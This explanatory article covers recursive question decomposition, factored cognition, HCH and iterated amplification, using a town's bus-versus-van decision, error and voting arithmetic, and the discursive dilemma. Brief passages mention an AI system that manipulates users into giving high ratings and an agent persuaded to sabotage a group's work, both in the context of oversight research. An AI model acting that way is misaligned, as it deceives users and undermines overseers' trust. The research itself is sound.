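# Splitting a large question among many people: recursive question decomposition, factored cognition and its limits

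## What it means to divide a question among many people

Recursive question decomposition is a way to answer a question too large for one person to work through in the time available. One person splits the question into smaller questions and passes each to somebody else, who may split it again. At each stage, someone combines the answers and passes the result back up. Each person needs to see only one small piece. The study of how far this can go is called factored cognition. Most of the work on it comes from AI safety researchers, who took it up in the second half of the 2010s, although the procedure doesn't require a computer.

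### One question about buses

Suppose that a town committee has to decide whether to replace its bus service with on-demand vans, which riders summon by app or telephone. The chair splits the matter into cost and service to existing riders and hands these to two members, each of whom splits once more:

- Should the town replace its buses with on-demand vans?
  - Would the vans cost the town less?
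    - What does the town pay for its buses each year?
    - What would it pay for the vans each year?
  - How would the vans serve people who ride the bus now?
    - How long would they wait for a van?
    - What would they pay for a trip, compared with the bus fare?

This is a question tree. The committee's question is the root. The four questions at the bottom are leaves, because the people who receive them answer them directly instead of splitting them further. An answerer is whoever handles one question, so this tree has seven answerers. Here they are people, but in much of the research they are AI models. The tree's depth, the number of splits between the root and the furthest leaf, is two. Its branching factor, the number of sub-questions an answerer splits a question into, is also two. An answerer's context is whatever the answerer sees besides the sub-question. For example, the member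 looking into waiting times might have a street map, or nothing at all. Recombination means forming the answer to a question from the answers to its sub-questions. It happens three times here, twice in the middle of the tree and once at the root.

The answerers in the imaginary town could look to Seminole County, Florida, which replaced eight bus routes with vans in January 2026. Mass Transit's *Seminole cutting Lynx bus routes this weekend* (2026) reports that the county had paid about $17 million for buses in the previous fiscal year and would pay the van operator about $5 million for the first year. The average wait for a van was 31 minutes, after some riders had complained of waiting more than an hour. A single bus ride cost $2, and the average van fare was $4.44. From these leaf answers, the member in charge of cost tells the chair that vans would cost less than a third as much as buses.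 The member in charge of service reports that riders would wait about half an hour and pay roughly double.

The chair now has to make a decision from two sentences. That means judging how many minutes of waiting a million dollars is worth, which more facts about vans won't settle. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, split a very similar problem, the comparison of two designs for a public transit system, and also observed that combining the answers takes value judgments, for instance about which risks to accept. Their split had a third branch, a search for risks and possible problems, which the committee's tree lacks, and the omission could matter. Wilson, North Carolina, replaced its buses with vans in 2020, and the service had difficulty finding drivers for early mornings and weekends even with higher wages and sign-on bonuses,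 according to the Federal Transit Administration's *Transforming Public Transit with a Rural On-Demand Microtransit Project* (2023). No answerer in the committee's tree would report a problem like this, because none of them was asked to look for problems.

### How a question tree differs from ordinary teamwork

People have always divided labour, usually without anything like a question tree. If the town hired a firm of consultants, one might study prices and another timetables, but all of them would have read the same brief. The one studying prices would know that the buses were at stake, would notice when a figure was irrelevant, and could ask a colleague questions. An answerer in a question tree may not even know that the town has buses. In the basic version, answerers receive a sub-question and return an answer, and cannot communicate in any other way.

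When people discuss a question in one room, everyone hears everything, and a misunderstanding about whether a price is per year or per ride takes ten seconds to clear up. But everyone also has to follow the whole conversation, which limits the size of problem the group can take on. In a tree, each answerer's reading can stay about the same length whether there are seven questions or seven thousand, which is the method's main attraction. However, each person may act sensibly on what they can see while the whole computation goes wrong, and the failure may go unnoticed because no one sees the big picture. Ought, the research organisation responsible for much of the early work on factored cognition, raised this worry in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*.

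### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes the project's aim as solving difficult problems with small contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". In its strongest form, the project's hypothesis is that any cognitive task can be split recursively into self-contained sub-tasks, each of which someone can solve in about ten minutes. A cognitive task is one that produces information, such as a proof, a summary of a novel, or advice about vans.

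The word "any" makes this a very strong claim. A single counterexample would refute it, though much of its practical interest would remain. The ten-minute limit is there to rule out learning. In that time a person can look something up, do a calculation or weigh a few considerations, but cannot master an unfamiliar field. Ought's illustration allows fifteen minutes for a question about supersymmetry, which someone who has never heard of that branch of physics has little hope of answering well. Ought then lets this person delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies, who are just as capable and motivated and also have fifteen minutes each, and then gives every copy 100 assistants of its own. The project set out to explore what, if anything, would still be out of reach. Ought's wording is weaker than the full-strength hypothesis, since it requires only that contributions be "mostly" context-free,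 and it is not obvious how much context that allows.

A sub-task is self-contained if someone who has never seen the root question can do it properly. Arithmetic is easy to divide into sub-tasks like this. In an example from Ought's taxonomy, a person who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 asks others for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019. The person then asks for the sum of those two results and another 5,019, which is 1,761,669. Whoever works out 50 × 5,019 doesn't need to know what it is for.

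The committee's leaves look just as simple, but the cost branch has already gone wrong. The $5 million for the vans and the $17 million for the buses are totals, and the vans carried far fewer people: about 700 a day in January 2026, against 3,500 to 4,200 on the buses by the county's own estimate. Over a year, that is nearly $20 a rider for the vans and $11 to $13 for the buses. The comparison is rough, since the $17 million also paid for routes that the county kept, and van ridership soon changed. FOX 35 Orlando's *Seminole County weighs future of Lynx service as costs rise* later reported about 1,100 van riders a day. That would lower the vans' cost to about $12 a rider if the total had stayed at $5 million, but the county had put more money into them by then. The member in charge of cost had given the chair totals that were true but misleading. To prevent this, whoever wrote the leaf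 questions would have had to know beforehand to ask for the cost per rider at a stated level of ridership.

Answers need the same care. Suppose an answerer receives the sub-question "How much did ridership grow in Wilson?" The figure is in the title of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *North Carolina's On-Demand Microtransit Service Increased Ridership by 58 Percent* (2025). Monthly rides rose from 9,000 in March 2021 to 14,200 in February 2022. But the vans had replaced the buses in 2020, so both counts are for the van service and don't show how its ridership compares with that of the buses. An answerer who knew what the chair was deciding would probably add that warning, but one who saw only the sub-question would have no reason to add it and would still have answered correctly.

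Much of the work moves to whoever splits the question. That person has to foresee what a stranger will need to know, decide what the stranger should report back, and write both down within the same ten minutes.

### HCH, a tree made of one person

Much of the theory sets such problems aside by assuming that all the answerers are the same person. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, first posted this idea in January 2016 and later reposted it under a forum name as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

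Readers of the post asked how the chain could end. One of them replied that it ends if Hugh behaves sensibly, answering a question when it is easy enough and otherwise splitting it into easier ones and consulting the machine on each. If he merely passes the question on unchanged, the chain never ends and no work gets done. Christiano conceded that when the chain never ends, the definition does not determine a single answer. He presented HCH as the best way he had found to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and admitted that it has plenty of problems. HCH is an ideal to reason about, since nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh.

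Iterated amplification, the training method that Christiano and colleagues proposed, uses an AI model to approximate such a tree. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the model, and the model learns to give the resulting answers directly. Repeating this with each improved model should bring its answers closer to those an enormous tree of people would have given, without anyone having to run the tree.

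Dividing a question among many people interests researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, as a way to supervise those systems. To train a system, people need to be able to tell good output from bad. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, which no single person can do or judge and whose real results may not be known for ten years. People usually fall back on something easy to measure. In their example, a system that pursues user satisfaction hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

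If people can judge small pieces reliably, and if the pieces combine into a sound answer to the whole question, then people might supervise answers too large for any one of them to judge. The 2018 paper did not test this with people. It used small algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program to split them. A 2022 tutorial with the same title as Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes a second advantage. When a system reasons in steps that people can understand, they can supervise those steps directly instead of waiting for the final result.

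### Real groups and copies of one person

A committee lacks most of what makes HCH convenient. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies of a model, each trained only to solve the problem in front of it, have no "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". A much smaller improvement is also enough to make collaboration between copies useful. If ten copies working together do ten percent better than one, that is enough to train on, while the same gain from a committee of ten people would be a poor use of their time.

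Hugh can send a two-line question to another Hugh and count on being understood, because they share a vocabulary and assumptions. Committee members know different things. One may have heard that van ridership grew in Wilson. Another may have read in *RTS ending its On Demand service next year* (Moule, 2026) that the transit agency in Rochester, New York, is giving up its on-demand vans and plans to expand some fixed routes. These two could answer the same leaf question quite differently, and the chair would hear from only one of them. But the variety can also help, because a committee might include someone who has tried to board a van in a wheelchair, while a thousand Hughs who have never tried may all fail to ask about it.

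Sources may also have a stake in the numbers they report. Lynx, the agency that ran Seminole County's buses, put average weekday ridership in the county at 6,644 in 2024, while the county, which was cutting the routes, estimated 3,500 to 4,200. Each had an interest in its figure, though they may have counted different things and both may have been honest. A leaf answerer who used Lynx's figure could get a cost per rider more than a third lower than one who used the county's, and the chair, two levels above, would see only the result.

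Members also want different things for their town. One bus rider quoted in Mass Transit, who crosses the county to look after her grandchildren, found the van fares steep, while a county commissioner stressed the savings to the taxpayer. In HCH the same Hugh combines the sub-answers at every step, so he would weigh these two concerns the same way throughout the tree. In a committee each answerer may weigh them differently, and the person at the root gives the final answer.

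The copies in HCH use up nobody's time, so it does no harm if a thousand of them prove the same thing. Volunteers have only a few evenings, and splitting a question adds the work of writing questions for strangers and reading their answers. In Ought's (2018) trials with small groups, reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided. The participants also had not settled on a rule for whether to use all the time allotted to their part of the tree or return some of it.

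## How a question tree runs, and how deep and wide it has to be

Running a question tree with real people first requires rules for what each person sees, how long they have, how many others they may consult, and what happens when an answer turns out to be wrong. Ought's taxonomy starts with an arrangement that is plainly too weak and adds these rules one at a time. In every arrangement, each person has 15 minutes for a short task, and the whole system may call on people a limited number of times.

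### From one answer to a tree with a budget

In the weakest arrangement, one person answers the whole question alone, so it can solve only what someone can solve in 15 minutes. Multiplying 351 by 5,019 takes much less than 15 minutes, so it is a poor test of the method, but it is a good illustration because every step fits on a page.

Several people could also work in turn. Each receives the question, the previous person's partial answer and the number of calls left. For example, one person might write that 300 × 5,019 is 1,505,700 and that 51 × 5,019 is still to do. Ought considers this much more powerful than a single answer, because the thinking, sketching and revising can continue for as long as there are people. But each person has to read the notes and write new ones within the 15 minutes, so the notes can't grow very long. Working in turn is also slow, because nobody can start until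 the previous person has finished.

Recursion lets a person answering a question ask other people sub-questions, and they can do the same. Each person has a workspace, which in Ought's example consists of a question, a body that records sub-questions with their answers, and a reply. When the person asked to calculate 351 × 5,019 types "What is 300 * 5019?" into the body, the answer 1,505,700 appears beside it. The other two sub-questions work the same way, and each of the three helpers could have split their own question further.

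A question tree with no limit on the number of calls is HCH. Ought wants a guarantee for finite trees, roughly that for any task and any achievable quality, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality. So each workspace gets a budget. An answerer who asks a sub-question states how much of the budget the helper may use, and the reply includes the amount used. If the root has ten calls to give away and allows the first helper four, but the helper uses only one, nine remain. The same rule could apply to time in Ought's trials, where participants had not agreed on whether to return what they didn't use.

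A time limit is harder to handle than a budget. If the root's 15 minutes keep running while the helpers work, the entire tree has to finish in 15 minutes. Pausing the clock gives the person at the root extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the limit. Ought prefers to pause the clock and also replace the person, so that one worker handles everything up to the first sub-question and another takes over when the answer arrives. Anything the first worker had in mind but did not write down is lost. Alternatively, the answerer could write a simple program for combining the answers before seeing them, such as "add the three results". That works well for multiplication, but the answerer cannot change the formula if an answer is surprising.

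### Pointers, and why a tree can compute anything

In the tree described so far, everything an answerer knows has to fit into a message. Ought points out that such a tree could not even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could hand the list to the person at the root. Pointers get around this. A pointer is a label for a piece of information, which an answerer can either open or pass on unopened. If the person at the root writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the brackets turn the numbers into pointers, and the helper sees "What is #1 * #2?" The helper can ask someone else whether #1 equals 1. If it did, the helper could return #2 as the product without seeing either number.

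A book works the same way. In Ought's example, which uses the opening of *Atlas Shrugged*, the first pointer opens to one sentence and another pointer to the rest. The answerer opens as many pointers as time allows and can hand the remaining text to others. Pointers make text easy to pass around, but anyone who needs to know what a passage means still has to open it or trust someone who has.

A tree with pointers can in principle carry out any computation. Ought sketches one argument for this using a Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple model of a computer. The machine has a long tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a fixed table of rules. At every step it reads one cell, and the symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any computer can run,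 provided the program is on its tape. In a question tree, a chain of pointers can serve as the tape, with each cell pointing to its neighbour on either side. An answerer opens one cell, looks up the rule, and passes the new state and the necessary pointers to the next answerer. Each step fits easily into fifteen minutes, and no answerer has to know what the program is for.

This is very little evidence about whether people can answer hard questions in this way. A single clerk with a table of rules and enough paper is universal in the same sense. The clerk could carry out a computation that designs a good bus service, but only if someone supplied the program. The factored cognition hypothesis is mostly about whether people with a few minutes each can together work out the steps of such a program. Speed matters as well. At one minute a step, a million steps would take almost two years without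 sleep, and a million steps is very few for a computer. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, is more informative here than universality.

Christiano sets a more demanding standard in *universality and security amplification*, where he calls an answerer universal if enough copies of it could form arbitrarily smart groups. He isn't sure that answerers who see only small pieces would meet this standard. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples may be able to translate a sentence without being able to say how, which leaves no steps to hand out. Christiano proposes to break such tasks down anyway and accept worse translations. After enough rounds, the answerers may know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He accepts that such a group would never solve some problems that one person can solve alone, but thinks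 this might be tolerable if the group learned to use outside knowledge well, including that of human experts.

### Conversations, corrections and inspection

In the scheme described so far, an answerer who gets a puzzling reply can only put a new question to a new person. Ought next adds pointers to answerers, which let an asker send a follow-up to the same person. In Ought's example, someone asks for the size of a football field, hears that it is 4,351 square metres, and then asks the same answerer, "What about a soccer field?" The answerer already knows what kind of figure to give and replies with 7,140 square metres. Each message produces a new version of the answerer, and the asker can return to any of them. The asker can also pass these pointers on, for instance to have two answerers debate a question.

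Strong HCH allows conversations of this kind, in which Hugh's copies send each other follow-up messages, and weak HCH doesn't. The difference matters less when the answerers are real people, because no one can store a person's state of mind and return to it later. Ought would give the follow-up to someone else, who would read the workspace and continue from there. This loses nothing important if the first person only worked out 50 × 5,019, but someone who has spent ten minutes studying a difficult contract knows things that the workspace may not contain.

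In all these versions a reply is final. If the person at the root makes a mistake, the overall answer is wrong, and a mistake lower down can have the same effect if the people who use that reply aren't careful. Suppose the helper with 50 × 5,019 drops a digit and returns 25,095 instead of 250,950. The root answer is then 1,535,814, not 1,761,669. Ought therefore considers persistent workspaces, which stay open after someone has replied. A later worker can correct the product, and the system then marks the workspace above as stale so that somebody redoes the sum. The first answer to a question can even be "I don't know", which later workers improve. Each person carries less responsibility, because they only have to make one small improvement or pass.

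When people can revise workspaces, something has to choose which one they work on next. An answerer can't, since each sees only one workspace. Ought thinks that going through all the workspaces repeatedly may be good enough in theory. It has only a "best guess" about how budgets would work with revision. Overwriting can also destroy information. In an example about how many dimes would fill a bathtub, a new result replaces the volume of a dime, so the next person to open the workspace won't find the volume.

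The last of these additions is an inspection command, which returns a pointer to the whole tree. An answerer can use it to ask how the other workspaces used their budgets, or whether any part of the tree searched through more than a million possibilities. If the pointer also covers the workspaces above, a helper can find out what their answer will be used for. For example, the committee member who looked up what the town pays for its buses could have seen that the chair needed the cost per rider.

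But whoever inspects the tree also has 15 minutes and can look at only a small part of it. Checking thousands of workspaces is itself a large question that needs its own tree. Ought suspects a bootstrapping problem. A system that could reason about large computations could use this ability to repair its own failures, but it may not acquire the ability until those failures are fixed.

### How many sub-questions fit into 15 minutes

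A tree's width depends mainly on how many answers one person can take in. An answerer with 15 minutes might spend three reading the question and writing the reply. If writing each sub-question and reading its answer takes two minutes, the remaining twelve are enough for six sub-questions. These assumed times are rather optimistic, since two minutes isn't long to write a question that a stranger will understand.

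If each question splits into six sub-questions, the number of answerers at each level grows from 1 to 6, 36, 216, 1,296 and, after five splits, 7,776 at the leaves. In general, a tree with branching factor b and depth d has bᵈ leaves and (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) calls in total, or 9,331 here. At 15 minutes a call, these take about 2,333 hours, or 58 forty-hour weeks, with five-sixths of that time spent on the leaves.

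The number of leaves depends heavily on the two minutes allowed for each sub-question. If a sub-question takes four minutes, an answerer can ask only three, and five splits give 243 leaves instead of 7,776. If it takes one minute, an answerer can ask twelve, and the same depth gives almost 250,000 leaves. Ought's illustration gives each person 100 assistants, which leaves nine seconds for each assistant even if the person never reads the original question. An answerer can reach that many people only by asking for something like "apply #1 to every item in the list #2" and having others go through the list. This is reasonable, but the person at the top then sees only a summary of the hundred results.

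Answers also have to be condensed at every level of the tree. If each answer is 100 words long, the people at the leaves write 777,600 words in total, and the person at the root reads 600. Each person in between combines six answers into one 100-word answer and has to choose what to leave out. Nothing of value is lost if the question is a sum, but if it is about how vans would serve current riders, the person who cuts 600 words to 100 may well drop the passage about wheelchairs.

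How deep a tree must be depends on how many leaves the task needs. If people have to sort a million items and each leaf can look at one, a tree with six branches per answerer needs eight levels of splitting, while one with three branches needs thirteen. For most questions of interest, nobody knows the number of leaves in advance. The answerers split until the pieces look easy or the budget runs out, and the budget may run out first.

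Elapsed time can be much shorter than working time. If every answerer sent out all six sub-questions at once, and enough people were available, the tree with 9,331 calls could finish in an hour and a half, since it has six levels that take 15 minutes each. In practice, some sub-questions depend on the answers to others. Even in Ought's multiplication example, nobody can ask for the final sum before the two products have come back.

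Ought also lists ways to save work, which it treats as separate from what a tree can achieve in theory. One is to store every response and reuse it when the same workspace comes up again. Pointers allow more reuse, because an answerer who decides how to deal with #1 × #2 without opening either pointer has decided it for every pair of numbers. Another is to put off each sub-question until someone needs its answer. If the cost branch shows that the town can't afford the vans, no one has to find out about waiting times. This saves work but makes the tree slower, because the questions have to be asked one after another.

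### How errors accumulate

Each call in a question tree is a chance for someone to make a mistake, and a large tree can have 9,331 calls. Suppose the root answer is right only if every call is right, each call has a 98% chance of being right, and one person's mistake doesn't affect the chance of another's. A small tree with two splits and four sub-questions per answerer has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 calls. The probability that all of them are right is 0.98²¹, or about 65%. For the larger tree, it is effectively zero. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives a similar calculation for AI systems: if a system misbehaves 1% of the time, combining ten of its decisions leads to a failure rate of 9.6%.

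Machines with unreliable parts have the same problem. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis recount in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* that John von Neumann proved such a machine can still compute reliably if each part fails rarely enough. His construction computes every intermediate result several times and takes the majority value.

The same can be done with people. Three people answer each question, and the system takes whatever at least two of them say. This goes wrong only if two or all three are mistaken, which happens with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. All 21 majorities are then right 97.5% of the time. The larger tree needs more votes:

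| Votes per call | Chance that one majority is wrong | All 21 right | All 9,331 right | Hours of work, larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 65% | practically 0 | 2,333 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 97.5% | 0.002% | 6,998 |
| 5 | 0.0078% | 99.8% | 48% | 11,664 |
| 7 | 0.0005% | 99.99% | 95% | 16,329 |

Seven votes thus turn a tree that would almost certainly fail into a fairly dependable one, with seven times the work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) derived a similar rule for language models, AI systems that work with text. Under their rule, the lead in votes an answer needs at each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They knew the steps in advance and could require answers to match exactly.

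Assuming that every call must be right is too pessimistic for many questions. If one leaf in the committee's tree gives the bus fare as $2.10 instead of $2, the final answer hardly changes. An answerer higher up may also notice an implausible figure. For example, the area Ought's taxonomy gives for a football field is about a thousand square metres too small, since a field of 120 by 53⅓ yards covers about 5,351 square metres. This is presumably a typing error and is harmless there, but in a real tree someone would have to know roughly how big a football field is to catch it.

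The table is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that the seven people share one set of sub-questions. If each of them asked six of their own, and seven people answered every one of those, five splits would produce more than 900 million leaf calls. So they must agree on how to split a question before anyone asks a sub-question. Their answers must also be comparable. A majority vote works for multiplying 50 by 5,019, because most of the seven will write the same number, but not for describing how the vans would serve bus riders, because they will write seven different paragraphs, several of which may be good. People can disagree even when choosing between finished answers, as Ought found with the judges in its experiments.

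Christiano calls the wider problem reliability amplification, which means combining several agents who usually behave well into a group that does so more reliably. He worries more about agents who stop cooperating than about slips in arithmetic. In *universality and security amplification*, he imagines a copy of himself who feels an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million, and hopes for a group that would want to on only one day in a billion. If the failures were independent and the votes easy to compare, a majority vote of three copies would fail on only about three days in a trillion.

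Real decisions seldom allow such a simple vote, so Christiano's scheme has three agents discuss a problem first. Each then proposes an action, and all three vote for every proposal they approve of. Their answers don't have to be identical, but the well-behaved agents must be better than chance at recognising a good proposal. Discussion takes time that they could have spent working on the problem. In the tree above, a five-minute discussion would cut the branching factor from six to three, so reaching at least 7,776 leaves would take nine splits instead of five. Discussion therefore makes a tree more reliable but less capable, and Christiano hopes that adding more levels gains back more capability than discussion takes away.

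### When everyone makes the same mistake

Voting helps only to the extent that people make different mistakes. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is so misleading that everybody gets it wrong in the same way. A tree of 9,331 questions then has only a 39% chance of containing none of them, and adding votes won't raise it. For the small tree of 21 questions, the chance is 99.8%.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much a shared tendency to err reduces the value of extra votes. If ρ is the correlation between any two voters, N votes are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, seven votes are worth about 3.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth no more than five. The formula describes the spread of the vote count and doesn't translate directly into an error rate. When the votes are repeated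 samples from one model, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right as the number of votes grows. Accuracy can still be good, because the right answer can win with less than half of the votes when the wrong answers are scattered.

Using different models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, concludes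 from a mathematical model that if errors tend to occur together, some error remains however large the committee is.

HCH is the extreme case of shared error, because all of Hugh's copies have the same misconceptions. A committee of different people is better protected, though its members may still have picked up the same error from, say, the same newspaper. Voting also can't supply a sub-question that all the voters have overlooked.

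Christiano makes the same point about bad behaviour. If a clever argument can persuade one copy of him to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten. He treats this as a separate problem, security amplification, which means making a group harder to mislead than any of its members. He proposes breaking the input into pieces too simple to mislead anyone. In his meta-execution scheme, the answerers use pointers and further sub-questions even to decide what to do next, so nobody has to take in the whole argument.

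For this to work, the simplest pieces must be safe. Christiano proposes checking this by generating random questions and looking for any that make a careful person behave badly. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 100 million such questions to contain no successful attack, and "pretty unsafe" with a number like 10³⁰. He doesn't know where in between the danger would start. These are intuitions, and he expects to replace the measure of complexity behind them. The approach also requires that people can judge an argument piece by piece. If they can't, splitting up a bad argument may only make it harder to recognise.

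### From no calculus to general relativity

Estimates of what a large tree could achieve are rare. In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, a reader, cousin_it, asked him for the hardest problem he could imagine a tree solving if it had ten levels and each person had a day to think and could send ten queries to the next level. Christiano guessed that it would be "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity.

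A tree with ten levels, counting the root, has nine splits. It needs 1 + 10 + 100 and so on up to a billion people, for a total of 1,111,111,111. If each person works for one day, that is about 1.1 billion person-days, or roughly 3 million years. The work could finish in ten days if a billion people were available and no query had to wait for another. Attention is less of a constraint than in the 15-minute tree, since ten queries in an eight-hour day leave 48 minutes for each.

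Mistakes would be a greater problem. With the same 98% reliability and independent errors, seven votes per call would leave about 6,000 wrong majorities in the tree. Getting every majority right with a probability of about 99% would take seventeen votes per call, and the total working time would rise to about 52 million years. That is less than three times as many votes per call as in the tree with 9,331 calls, although this tree has more than 100,000 times as many calls. But in a tree this large, a question that misleads everybody matters even if it comes up only once in a billion calls.

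Christiano cautioned that the answer depends on the person and is hard to know, that he had in mind a version with pointers, and that "most people aren't so optimistic". He also didn't say what the people in the tree would have available to read. Working through existing textbooks on general relativity is far easier than inventing both calculus and the theory, so his guess is much bolder if he meant that they would have to invent both.

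Cousin_it doubted the estimate, because one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. Nobody in the tree could learn it and then use it, so the workspaces would have to hold the knowledge in a form that a newcomer can apply within hours. Someone at the bottom might check a line of algebra by following written rules. It is much harder to picture how people near the top would recognise, on their first day of thinking about physics, that a question about curved space is worth a tenth of the whole effort. Cousin_it asked Christiano to describe a typical day at each level, but the thread contains no reply.

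## Recombining answers from people who disagree

Seven votes on one sub-question can turn several unreliable answers into a dependable one. But the person at the root has to combine answers to different questions. When people disagree, majority votes on the parts of a question can contradict a majority vote on the whole, even if nobody has made a logical error.

### Majorities that contradict each other

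Suppose that the town committee agrees to adopt the vans only if they are cheaper than the buses and also serve riders as well. Three members, Judith, Omar and Pat, look into both conditions and reach these views:

| | Are the vans cheaper? | Do they serve riders as well? | Adopt the vans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judith | yes | no | no |
| Omar | no | yes | no |
| Pat | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

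The majority's three answers contradict each other, even though each member's are consistent. Two of the three members accept each condition, so by the committee's rule the town should adopt the vans, but two of the three oppose adopting them. This happens because a different pair accepts each condition, and only Pat accepts both. If the committee voted only at the leaves of a question tree, the town would adopt the vans, and the chair might never find out that most of the committee opposes them.

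Legal scholars first noticed this in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and three judges can divide over these points exactly as the committee does. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) treat this as a general difficulty for groups that reason together, known as the discursive dilemma. With three conditions, a majority can accept each condition while everyone rejects the conclusion. In their example, employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different condition, so every condition passes two to one, although all three oppose the sacrifice.

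HCH largely avoids the dilemma because copies of Hugh who have seen the same evidence would presumably agree, but a real committee needs a way to deal with it.

### Why no voting rule fixes it

The obvious remedy is a better voting rule, such as a two-thirds majority. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet a short list of modest-looking requirements. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent statements, such as "the vans are cheaper" and "the vans serve riders as well", along with the statement that both are true and its denial. The rule has to satisfy three conditions:

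- It works for every combination of opinions the members might hold, as long as each member's own opinions are complete and logical (universal domain).
- It gives no member special weight, so the result stays the same if two members swap opinions (anonymity).
- It handles all statements alike, and the group's view of a statement depends only on what the members think of that statement (systematicity).

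The group's opinions must also meet the same conditions as each member's. For every statement, the group must accept either the statement or its denial, never both, and it must accept whatever follows from the other statements it accepts.

The committee's table is enough to prove the theorem for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many members believe it. Two members believe that the vans are cheaper, two believe that they serve riders as well, and two, Judith and Omar, believe that they don't do both. The rule must therefore accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it has to accept the denial of the third, which is that the vans do both. That implies that they are cheaper, which the group has declined to accept. List's proof extends this to larger odd-numbered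 groups by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both. In an even-numbered group, exactly half the members may believe that the vans do both, and the rule then has to accept both that statement and its denial, or neither.

A group can avoid this problem only by giving something up. List and Pettit consider six options and dismiss two, living with contradictions and ignoring the consequences of one's own views. The committee could let the chair decide whenever the votes conflict, which gives up anonymity. It could also require more than a simple majority. With k statements to vote on, a threshold above (k − 1)/k rules out contradictions. The committee has three statements, so it needs more than two-thirds. In a group of three that means everyone must agree, so the committee would reach no view about the vans.

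Members could also discuss the statements until their opinions are less scattered. Majority voting works in an odd-numbered group if the members can stand in a line so that, for each statement, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every statement. Judith, Omar and Pat can't be lined up this way. List and Pettit leave open whether discussion generally brings people closer to such an ordering.

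The remaining option is to vote only on certain statements and derive the rest from them. This is how a question tree with votes at the leaves works, and it gives up systematicity. But the group has to agree on which statements to vote on, and List and Pettit see no neutral test for choosing them. A member who knows that Rochester's transit agency is giving up its on-demand vans may be surer that the whole plan is a mistake than of anything about costs or waiting times. This person could reasonably conclude that one of the favourable leaf answers must be wrong. A leaf answerer who hasn't seen the root question can't reason this way, so whoever splits the question in effect chooses the premises for everybody.

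### Voting on the conditions or on the plan

If there is a correct answer to whether the vans meet both conditions, one kind of vote may find it more often than the other. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two mathematically in *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006) and in a shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*. Their example is a university department that should give a lecturer tenure only if both teaching and research are good enough. In the premise-based procedure, members vote on each condition, and the results determine the conclusion. In the conclusion-based procedure, each member works out the conclusion individually and votes only on that.

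Suppose that each of the three committee members has a 70% chance of being right about each condition, and that all these chances are independent. A majority is then right about a given condition with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. If both conditions are true, votes on the conditions lead to adoption with probability 0.784², or about 61%. A single member recognises both conditions, and so supports the plan, with probability 0.7², or 49%, and a majority of three such members has very nearly the same probability. The other cases follow in the same way:

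| Conditions that are really true | Chance of adoption, voting on the conditions | Chance of adoption, voting on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| Exactly one | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% |

Voting on the conditions adopts more good plans than voting on the plan, but also more bad ones, so the better procedure depends on how common good plans are. If each condition is as likely to be true as false, only a quarter of plans deserve adoption, and the committee decides correctly 80.7% of the time when it votes on the conditions and 80.9% when it votes on the plan. Voting on the conditions is more accurate once each condition has more than about a 51% chance of being true. The consequences of a mistake also matter. A town that sells its buses may find them hard to replace, which is a reason to prefer voting on the plan, because it adopts fewer bad plans.

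The larger the group, the stronger the case for voting on the conditions. With 101 members of the same reliability, the majority would almost certainly be right about both conditions. If they voted on the plan instead, the chance that they adopted a good one would fall from 49% to about 42%, because each member is slightly more likely to reject a good plan than to support it, and majority voting in a large group magnifies that difference. To avoid this with two conditions, members have to be right about each more than 70.7% of the time, the square root of one half. With six conditions, as many as an answerer in the 15-minute tree could ask about, they would need 89%. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that voting on the conclusion does better mainly in small groups of not very reliable people, when few proposals meet the standard.

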